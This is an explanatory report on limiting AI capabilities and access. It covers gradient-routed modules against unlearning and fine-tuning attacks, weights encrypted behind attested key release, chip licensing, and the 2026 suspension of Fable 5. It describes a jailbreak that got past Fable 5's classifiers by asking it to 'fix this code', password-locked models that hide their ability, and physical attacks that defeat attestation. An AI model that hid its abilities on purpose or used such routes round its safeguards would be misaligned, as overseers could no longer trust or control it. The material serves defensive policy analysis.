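The second experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each restricted subject added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total. The specialist code was Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods.

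Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction, called an adapter, for each large table of weights. The correction is the product of two much thinner tables. In this model, a table linking 1,600 numbers to 6,400 has 10.24 million weights, while a correction with thin tables of width 128 has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400), or about 1.02 million. The researchers trained a base model on general text only and then fitted one adapter for each subject. A developer can remove an adapter as easily as a GRAM module.

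MaxEnt, from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), is an unlearning method for finished models. The paper argues that nobody can predict how a model retrained without the forget set would behave, so unlearning needs another target. MaxEnt trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set by spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens.

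To test resistance to fine-tuning, Roland and colleagues trained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and recorded the best result. The table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no restricted subject and four with one restricted subject each.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
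|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA (one model) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (five models) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to work best before the attack, which undid most of its effect. This agrees with earlier evidence that unlearning in finished models mostly suppresses knowledge. GRAM came close to filtering, but under fine-tuning its model recovered somewhat more of the restricted knowledge than models trained with filtering or LoRA, probably because its general weights had learned from some of the restricted text.

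On the subjects it kept, GRAM did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues think training on all four subjects helped with each one. But GRAM also trained on restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, to offset a weakness in how the training program combined batches, so some of the advantage may come from repetition.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure means that, without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did about three-quarters of the way through training. Those papers covered operating systems, networks and cryptography, much of which a model can learn from ordinary code and computer science, whereas Lisp's unusual syntax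 appears almost nowhere outside Lisp code.

LoRA, a standard technique among developers, matched or slightly beat GRAM in this table. GRAM's clearest advantage came when all four modules were on. Its ratio for virology was then 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the virology module alone, and its ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. With all four LoRA adapters on, the ratio for virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and the ratio for general text from 0.95 to 0.76. The reported scores cover six of the sixteen configurations, and none with two or three modules on.

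### Training with half the labels missing

All this assumes the developer knows which texts are about virology. In another test, with 400-million-weight models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text. The filter and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module for that text and trained all the weights.

With all restricted subjects removed, GRAM's ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This is probably because the virology module already predicts virology text well, so it absorbs most of what the model learns from an unlabelled virology paper. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, with GRAM at 0.76, filtering at 0.85 and LoRA at 0.86.

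GRAM's tolerance of missing labels is probably the best reason to prefer it, because developers of large models never have perfect labels. However, the test removed labels at random. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document consistently, such as a virology protocol inside a long article on farming. A module trained without labelled examples of that kind may absorb less from such documents.

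### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, with more training text for larger models. The table shows the ratios for removed subjects in models that kept only virology.

| Weights | Filtering, before → after fine-tuning | GRAM, before → after | LoRA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 0.65 → 1.02 |
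| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Removal improved with model size for all three methods, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline model gains mostly general language skill from any text, while a large one gains specialised knowledge that general text can't supply.

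The growing resistance to fine-tuning at larger model sizes is less impressive than it looks, because the attack used half a million tokens per subject at every size. That was over 20 percent of what the smallest baseline had seen on each subject, but only about 0.2 percent of what the largest had seen. An attacker with a large model could collect more text.

The ratios also compare each model only with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they had lost. If compute is roughly estimated as weights times tokens, the largest baseline used about 10,000 times as much as the smallest. A model with a ratio of 42 percent against the largest baseline can therefore still know far more than one with a ratio of 70 percent against the smallest. A developer worried about what a model can help someone do needs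 a limit on absolute ability, which the compute ratio doesn't provide.

### Deleting a module or switching it off

A developer using GRAM can delete the restricted modules and publish the rest as an open-weight model. It can also keep the complete model on its own servers and turn modules on or off for each customer, so that an approved laboratory has the virology module and everyone else does not. This second use requires a way to decide which customers get which modules. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and requiring users to pass a check for each category, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate.

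Someone who can only send prompts cannot use a module that is off, because no wording can turn it on. Refusal training offers less protection because the knowledge is always active and a clever prompt may bring it out. To get around a module being off, an attacker would have to take over an approved account or supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

Roland and colleagues don't discuss theft, but their design implies that switching a module off doesn't protect it if someone steals the weights. "Off" is a zero in the program that runs the model, and the thief can run the same weights with a program that has a one there. This requires no fine-tuning, so a module that is only switched off is weaker against theft than RMU, which took fine-tuning on ten passages to undo. If the developer has deleted the module, the stolen file doesn't contain its weights, and the thief has to find suitable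 text and train the knowledge in again, as with a filtered model.

Deleting a module protects only the copies of the model that lack it. A developer that serves approved laboratories has to keep the module somewhere, and backups made during training also contain it. As a compromise, the developer could run the public service from copies without the modules and keep the complete model on a few better-guarded machines.

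The modules would then be attractive targets for theft. Each one in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the developer had also published the general weights, a thief would need to copy only that file.

### What GRAM has not been tested on

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. No developer has tried the method in a production training run, where it would add considerable complexity.

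All the results measure how well the models predict text. Text prediction usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but Proud and Fram's Perl experiments showed that the two can differ widely when a developer removes a skill. Nobody has yet shown that a GRAM model without its cybersecurity module is worse at breaking into computers.

Roland and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions and holds conversations would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the general weights were trained on conversations about virology while the virology module was on, they could pick up some of the module's knowledge.

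Finally, some subjects, such as biology and virology, may overlap too much to separate. Cloud and colleagues hoped gradient routing could isolate a narrower ability than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. The cybersecurity ratio of 0.76 suggests small models already have this problem.

### Could a model work out what is missing?

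Barez and colleagues objected to unlearning on the grounds that a capable model might rebuild deleted knowledge from what remains, and this objection also applies to GRAM. There is some evidence that models can infer missing facts during training without writing out any reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified the city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, but performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns.

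The experiment also made inference easier than it would be for a dangerous pathogen. It supplied about 5,000 consistent clues to each hidden city, and the model had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to connect it to a new name. Hints about a pathogen would be fewer and less consistent, and the model might have no existing knowledge to connect them to.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar ability in GPT-4o. After training on descriptions of fictional chatbots, the model inferred which chatbot had produced a set of replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. All these models are now much less capable than the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

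Models that reason step by step before answering can also recover removed information by combining facts in their written reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning more strictly for such models, requiring that the forgotten information not reappear in the reasoning either, even through indirect reconstruction. By this standard, deleting a module would not be enough if the model could still work out its contents from the knowledge in its general weights.

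One participant in the discussion of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong accepts that the objection applies to both GRAM and filtering, but argues that both remain useful. Suppose a user pastes a large amount of virology into the prompt so that the model can derive the dangerous part. The developer of a hosted model can monitor the prompt and step in before the model answers. The model also has to process perhaps millions of tokens first, which takes more compute than using knowledge it already has.

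This is a good reply for hosted models when the missing knowledge arrives in the prompt. It is weaker when the model infers the knowledge from its training text, because the prompt may then contain nothing suspicious for the developer to detect. With an open-weight or stolen model, nobody is monitoring the prompts, so the only obstacle left is the extra effort. Roland and colleagues' experiments don't show how much effort that would be, because they measured how well models predict text, not what the models can work out.

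## Weights and chips that stop working without a renewed key

A file of plain weights can't expire because it has no clock and no running program. A developer could write an end date into the file, but the date has an effect only if the program running the model checks it, and whoever has the file can use a different program or set the computer's clock back.

Expiry therefore has to depend on something outside the file that the holder can't alter, usually a secret key. The developer encrypts the weights, and anyone who wants to run the model needs the key to decrypt them. A typical key has 256 bits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. The developer then has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a file of perhaps hundreds of gigabytes. But encryption alone doesn't make the weights expire, because a customer who obtains the key once can decrypt the weights, save them and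 run the model indefinitely.

So the customer's machine has to use the key without revealing it to the customer. It also has to hide the weights, which must be readable somewhere while the model runs because, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, the model's arithmetic needs direct access to their values.

### How NVIDIA's design releases a key

NVIDIA has published a design for running one company's proprietary model on another company's machine. For example, a hospital may want to run a model on its own server so that patient records never leave the building, but the developer doesn't want the hospital to have the weights.

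The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a modern server processor can encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) so that the operator of the real computer cannot read it. The graphics chip (GPU) that does most of a model's arithmetic needs similar protection. This became possible only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

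NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out nine steps, which reduce to these:

1. The developer packages the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating when a machine may have the key. It stores the key and the policy in a key-management service.
2. The customer's staff start a protected virtual machine from the developer's package.
3. A verifier sends that machine a nonce, a random number for one use only.
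4. The processor and GPU return attestation, which is signed evidence of which hardware and software are running. The evidence includes the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the values in the policy.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the key into the protected machine over a secure channel.
7. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

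The evidence identifies software by its measurement, a short fingerprint computed from the code. If the hospital adds a line that copies the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the check fails. The nonce stops the hospital from altering the software and then resending evidence recorded before the change. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to refuse the key if any part of the evidence doesn't match, and to log each key release without recording prompts or weights.

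### After the key has been released

A developer could put an end date in the policy, so that the service stops releasing the key after 31 December. The same check would also enforce revocation. For instance, the verifier rejects a machine if the chip's maker has cancelled the certificates that authenticate it.

Both measures apply only when a machine requests the key. NVIDIA's nine steps end when the model starts accepting requests, and none of them recalls a key or makes a running machine request it again. A hospital whose contract ended on 31 December could therefore keep using the model until its virtual machine restarted and needed the key again, which might be months later. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a cluster version that keeps readable weights inside the protected environment and removes temporary files at shutdown.

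To stop a machine that is already running, the developer has to make it renew its permission regularly.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the protected-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose models run on customers' machines. The design includes regular key renewal. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said it "protects the model from the customer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

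The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present. The developer and the custodian who operates the key service both sign it. The service releases the model key much as in NVIDIA's design. The protected machine also creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The service encrypts the model key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. An attacker who passes along another machine's evidence therefore can't decrypt the model key.

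In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a protected machine that must renew its authorization on a fixed schedule. If the authorization lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The schedule involves a trade-off. Suppose each authorization lasts for a time L and the machine renews it every r, where r is shorter than L. Then

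longest use after the developer withdraws permission = L,

longest failure of the key service that does no harm = L − r.

If a key lasts seven days and the customer renews it daily, the customer can keep working through a six-day outage, but a customer who has lost permission can also continue for up to seven days. If the key lasts one hour and the customer renews it every ten minutes, those limits fall to 50 minutes and one hour. A developer can't cut off unauthorized use much sooner without making its customers more vulnerable to outages.

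Renewal works only if the software in the protected machine enforces it. The customer can't change that software without changing its measurement, but might be able to deceive it. If the software gets the time from the customer's computer, the customer can stop the clock, so Siddique tells deployment teams to find a suitable time source. He also warns that a program's record of deleting a key doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory, a problem that a later section covers. Deleting the key isn't enough, because the machine has already used it to decrypt the weights. The machine also has to stop serving the model and clear the weights.

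Approved software can also be unsafe. If the approved program can export the weights, a machine running it will still pass every check.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on protected servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs both sides of the exchange in a single ordinary program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the service released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The standard's 91 tests also use artificial certificates, and they skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. The tests are good evidence that the rules work as written, but a developer would have to test the hardware separately.

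The standard's future is unclear. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported in October that Anthropic had bought Opaque. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, writes that Anthropic is taking on the team while Opaque winds down. LeMagIT (2026), in *IA et informatique confidentielle*, expects Anthropic to use the technology to secure the work of AI agents, which is a different purpose from controlling weights on customers' machines.

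### Locks inside the model

Some researchers have tried to avoid special hardware by building the lock into the model, so that anyone can download the file but nobody can use it without permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, call such a model open, monetizable and loyal. For each input x, the user asks the owner for a signed permission s. If M is the original model, the published version M′ should satisfy

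M′(x, s) = M(x) if s is a valid permission for x,

and should otherwise produce something useless. The owner could then end all use of the model by ceasing to sign permissions.

The hard part is keeping the user from removing the check. If the program checks the permission and then runs ordinary weights, the user can delete the check. Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can understand how it works, might make the check inseparable from the weights. But Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its code reveals no more than running it would. Their proof leaves open whether some method could work for neural networks. Cryptographers have since developed general methods that aim for a weaker guarantee, but these are much too slow for a large model.

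Even a perfectly obfuscated program couldn't reliably count its own uses, because the user can copy it and start again. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) makes this point and proposes a solution that needs a small hardware memory that can be read only once. OML avoids the problem by requiring a new permission for each new input, but the owner must then be available for every request, much as with a hosted model.

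Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, would give the owner similar control. The user could run the encrypted model, but the answer would also be encrypted, and the owner could refuse to decrypt it. This is still far slower than ordinary computation for large models.

The first practical version of OML takes the weaker approach of fine-tuning secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into the model. An owner who suspects that a company is running the model without permission can ask the company's service a secret question and check for the secret answer. This may help the owner enforce a contract, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Detection is also unreliable against a determined opponent. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely evaded ten recent fingerprinting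 schemes while keeping the models useful.

Training a model to show its full ability only when given a password is no safer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied hidden abilities by training models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password, which shows that the training had suppressed the ability, as RMU does, and not removed it.

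Other schemes scramble the weights themselves, for example by shuffling them in an order that only the key reveals. These schemes amount to encryption, so once a customer's ordinary computer has unscrambled the weights, the customer can save them.

### Chips that count down

A government could control the chips instead of the model. Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it holds an unused licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't need a network connection, since its owner can load the licence from a file.

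James Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*. Manufacturers could add it to existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie estimated that this might take less than a year for chips with three fairly common security features.

A chip that enforces licences needs firmware verification, which makes it reject any firmware its manufacturer hasn't signed. Without it, the owner could install a version that doesn't check for licences. The chip also needs rollback protection, or the owner could reinstall genuine firmware from before the licence check was added. It also needs secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that the owner can't restore a licence the chip has already used. Public documentation suggests that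 NVIDIA's H100 has all three features.

Suppose a regulator signs licence number 7 for one chip, allowing 720 hours of operation. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the licence number, which must be higher than that of the last licence it accepted. It then records the number 7 and a balance of 720 hours. Before each hour of work, it deducts one hour. (If it deducted the hour afterwards, the owner could get free use by cutting the power after 59 minutes.)

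A thief steals the chip after it has run for 500 hours. The thief can use it for another 220 hours, or a little over nine days. The thief can't reload licence 7, because the chip has already recorded that number, or use another chip's licence, because it names a different device. When the hours run out, the chip stops until the regulator issues licence 8.

This countdown runs only while the chip is in use, so it doesn't end on a fixed date. The 720 hours last 30 days if the chip runs continuously and 60 days if it runs half the time, while a chip in storage keeps its remaining hours for years. To enforce a calendar date, the chip would need a trustworthy clock that keeps running without outside power.

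The licence also doesn't control which model the chip runs. Petrie's main concern was unregulated training of powerful models, which takes so many chips that a regulator could limit it by limiting licences. A training run of 30 million chip-hours, roughly what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, would use about 41,700 licences of 720 hours each. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips, and a thief might find enough that don't require a licence.

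### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence that only counts hours of use applies the same limit to a hospital and a weapons programme. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposal for chips that could enforce more detailed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure no serious developer can evade them.

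*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called a flexHEG, which has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from physical tampering. The system would be open source so that buyers and governments could inspect it, and its rules could change after installation. In principle, a flexHEG could combine the designs above, for example by decrypting a certain model only until a certain date and only on a chip with a valid licence.

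The companion report *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers several ways to build this. Manufacturers could design the parts into new chips, fit them to existing ones, or change only the firmware or software. In one design, the guarantee processor acts as an interlock. The chip's data has to pass through it, so it can block forbidden work as well as record it. Manufacturers could also adapt the network controller, which already handles traffic between a chip and the rest of a data centre.

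In 2026 flexHEGs are still a proposal, with some engineering problems unsolved. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* recommends a publicly backed research programme to develop this kind of hardware. Its case is partly commercial, since a country could export AI chips more widely if it could verify how buyers use them. Firmware licensing could be ready sooner than flexHEGs but offers weaker physical protection, and the key-release designs already work with chips on sale.

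### What three attackers could do

These designs have different weak points. The table covers someone who copies the model file, someone who controls the machine running it, and an insider who holds the secret the lock depends on.

| Design | Copies the file | Controls the machine | Insider with the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's key release | Cannot read it | Needs a flaw or a physical attack to get the weights | Can decrypt any copy |
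| OPAQUE's renewable permission | Cannot read it | The same, but an intact machine stops when permission lapses | Can decrypt any copy |
| Password trained into the model | Can fine-tune the lock away | Can fine-tune the lock away | Can use the password on any copy |
| Offline chip licence | Can run plain weights on any working chip | Has to defeat the licence check on each chip | Can license any chip |
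| FlexHEG (proposed) | Depends on whether the weights are encrypted | Has to defeat the enclosure | Could approve new rules |

Encryption protects best against a thief who copies only the encrypted file. The thief can't use the file without the key, so expiry has no period of misuse to shorten. The danger is that the key leaks later. The developer can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but the old one will still open the thief's copy. Renewal doesn't help either, because it only extends a machine's permission to hold a key, and the thief can use a leaked key without that permission. Expiring permission therefore limits machines that comply with the renewal check and customers who have lost their rights, but it can't disable a decrypted copy.

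Someone who controls the machine is harder to stop. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read protected memory or take unencrypted weights from a disk. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that leak from a running machine. Flaws in the protected software can also leak data. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that software and hardware weaknesses undermine the guarantees of trusted execution environments.

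Physical attacks on these systems can be cheap. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text each time, and the resulting patterns helped the researchers recover secret keys. On some fully updated machines, these included the keys used to sign attestations. The researchers could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs. An attacker with a signing key could pretend to be an approved machine and request the model key. The service could not detect this because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether or not someone has extracted the signing key.

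The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. For a commercial cloud, it is reasonable to reply that most thieves have neither, and that a developer can restrict keys to machines in data centres it trusts. But OPAQUE's standard is meant for customers who insist on running their own machines. If a hostile government owns the building, its engineers can take as long as they need to carry out the attack.

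The same reply is stronger for chips. Someone evading offline licensing may have to attack every chip, while a weight thief has to succeed only once because one decrypted copy can be duplicated without limit. Petrie accepts that the firmware design is open to physical attack, but argues that the attack may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If each chip took a specialist two days, for example, 10,000 chips would take one person about 55 years. A firmware flaw that attackers could exploit on every chip would remove this advantage.

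An insider who has the key and an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt them on an ordinary computer without attestation, and no later expiry will affect the decrypted copy. NVIDIA's threat model excludes a corrupt administrator of the key service. This matters because NVIDIA's design places the service on the customer's premises, so the customer's own staff must not be able to read the keys. OPAQUE requires signatures from both the developer and the custodian to change the policy, but this doesn't prevent theft by someone who can read the key.

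One remedy is to split the key K. The developer chooses a random number A, calculates

B = (K − A) mod 2^256,

and gives A and B to different people. Either number alone reveals nothing about K, and the protected machine can add them together when it needs the key. An insider would then need an accomplice. Splitting the key doesn't protect against the developer's own employees who can already reach the plain weights.

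Chip licences depend on the regulator's signing key staying secret. Anyone who stole it could forge licences for any chip that relies on it. The manufacturer could release firmware that accepts only licences signed with a new key, but owners who wanted to keep using forged licences would have no reason to install it.

### Outages and abuse of the shut-off

Any system that stops when a key expires will sometimes stop by mistake. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. A hospital that depended on a model that needed a renewed key could lose access in the same way, or because the developer went out of business.

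A longer authorization reduces the danger, but it also gives a customer whose access has been withdrawn more time to use the model. Running several key services in different places helps too, but gives an attacker more targets. The hospital could also keep a less capable model, without an expiring key, as a backup. NVIDIA's design doesn't try to guarantee service. The operator can always switch the machine off or block its network, and protected computing can't prevent that.

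The objection about abuse is more serious for chips than for models. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature. NVIDIA's own key-release design lets one company withhold a model from another, but that affects a single model under a contract. If a regulator refused a chip licence, everything the owner ran on that chip would stop.

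Offline licensing has no command that switches off a chip at once. A regulator can only decline to issue the next licence, so the owner has at least until the current one runs out to object or go to court. A hacker who stole the signing key could license more chips but couldn't shut down those with valid licences. These are advantages over a remote switch, but a government that controlled the licences for another country's chips could still threaten to let them run out, and neither open-source code nor a secure enclosure would prevent that.

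Requiring several countries to approve any refusal to renew a key would make such threats harder to carry out, though it would also slow the response to a real danger. Longer licences would also help, but they would give a thief or a banned user more hours of use.

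## Ending access to hosted models: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 3

A developer that hosts a model can cut people off by having its servers refuse their requests, with no need for a special key or chip. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to cut off every user of its two newest models within hours, and it restored access less than three weeks later. Developers also end access by retiring old models on dates they publish in advance. Neither suspending nor retiring a model deletes its weights.

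### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions instead.

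On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic left them running. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

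The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, while its other models kept working.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners.

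### A cyber weapon or a request to fix code

In his letter, Lutnick gave the risk of foreign military use as the reason for the order. According to Reuters' account of the letter, carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that Amazon's jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model.

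Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic later tested could do the same, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would stop nearly all releases of advanced models if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

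Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", a request programmers make every day. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, although the government may have had evidence it did not publish. A government that suspects a serious flaw also has some reason to act before it is sure, since access to a hosted model can be restored if the suspicion proves wrong.

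It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because users who prompt the model never receive its weights or source code. It adds that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, whereas the order covered nearly every foreigner. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters don't need other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

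Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, which was part of the problem. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, because other models could do the same work, but high on ease of use. Anthropic has an interest in where the threshold lies, so a government would want its own evaluators to score jailbreaks.

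### Speed and precision

The shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the letter. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for more than three days by then, and most of that time passed before Amazon reported the jailbreak. A faster shutdown would have made little difference. The exposure window for a hosted model depends mainly on how long someone takes to notice a problem and convince the people in charge that it is serious.

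Withdrawal also can't take back answers the model has already given. An attacker who had used Fable 5 to find a flaw on June 10 would still have known about it on June 13, and someone who had collected many answers could still train another model on them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which makes misuse easier to trace but also means storing more sensitive records that someone could steal.

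The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, because Anthropic could only sort users by what it knew about their accounts. The June 26 letter approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic could restore their access without checking each user's nationality. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two US presidents, suspects that the government wanted to block everyone from the start and used export controls as the legal tool.

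A more precise option was to block the behaviour and leave the rest of the model available. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one. Building the classifier and satisfying the government took Anthropic about two weeks, far longer than it took to refuse all requests. In an emergency, a developer might have to suspend the whole model first and narrow the restriction later.

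### What the shutdown cost

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that defenders need these abilities too. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so this example shows how such models can help defenders, but not how much defenders lost in June.

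The shutdown had political as well as practical effects abroad. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They had had the model for only three days, which is little time to become dependent on it. Withdrawing a model that a hospital had used for a year would do much more damage. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that running American services in French data centres would not prevent a shutdown. The developer would still control whether the service ran.

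Other developers also changed their plans. After a request from the administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models. The threat of revocation may therefore restrict access even when the government doesn't act on it. This could prevent a dangerous release, but without a published standard, developers have to guess what the government will tolerate.

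### Approval without an end date

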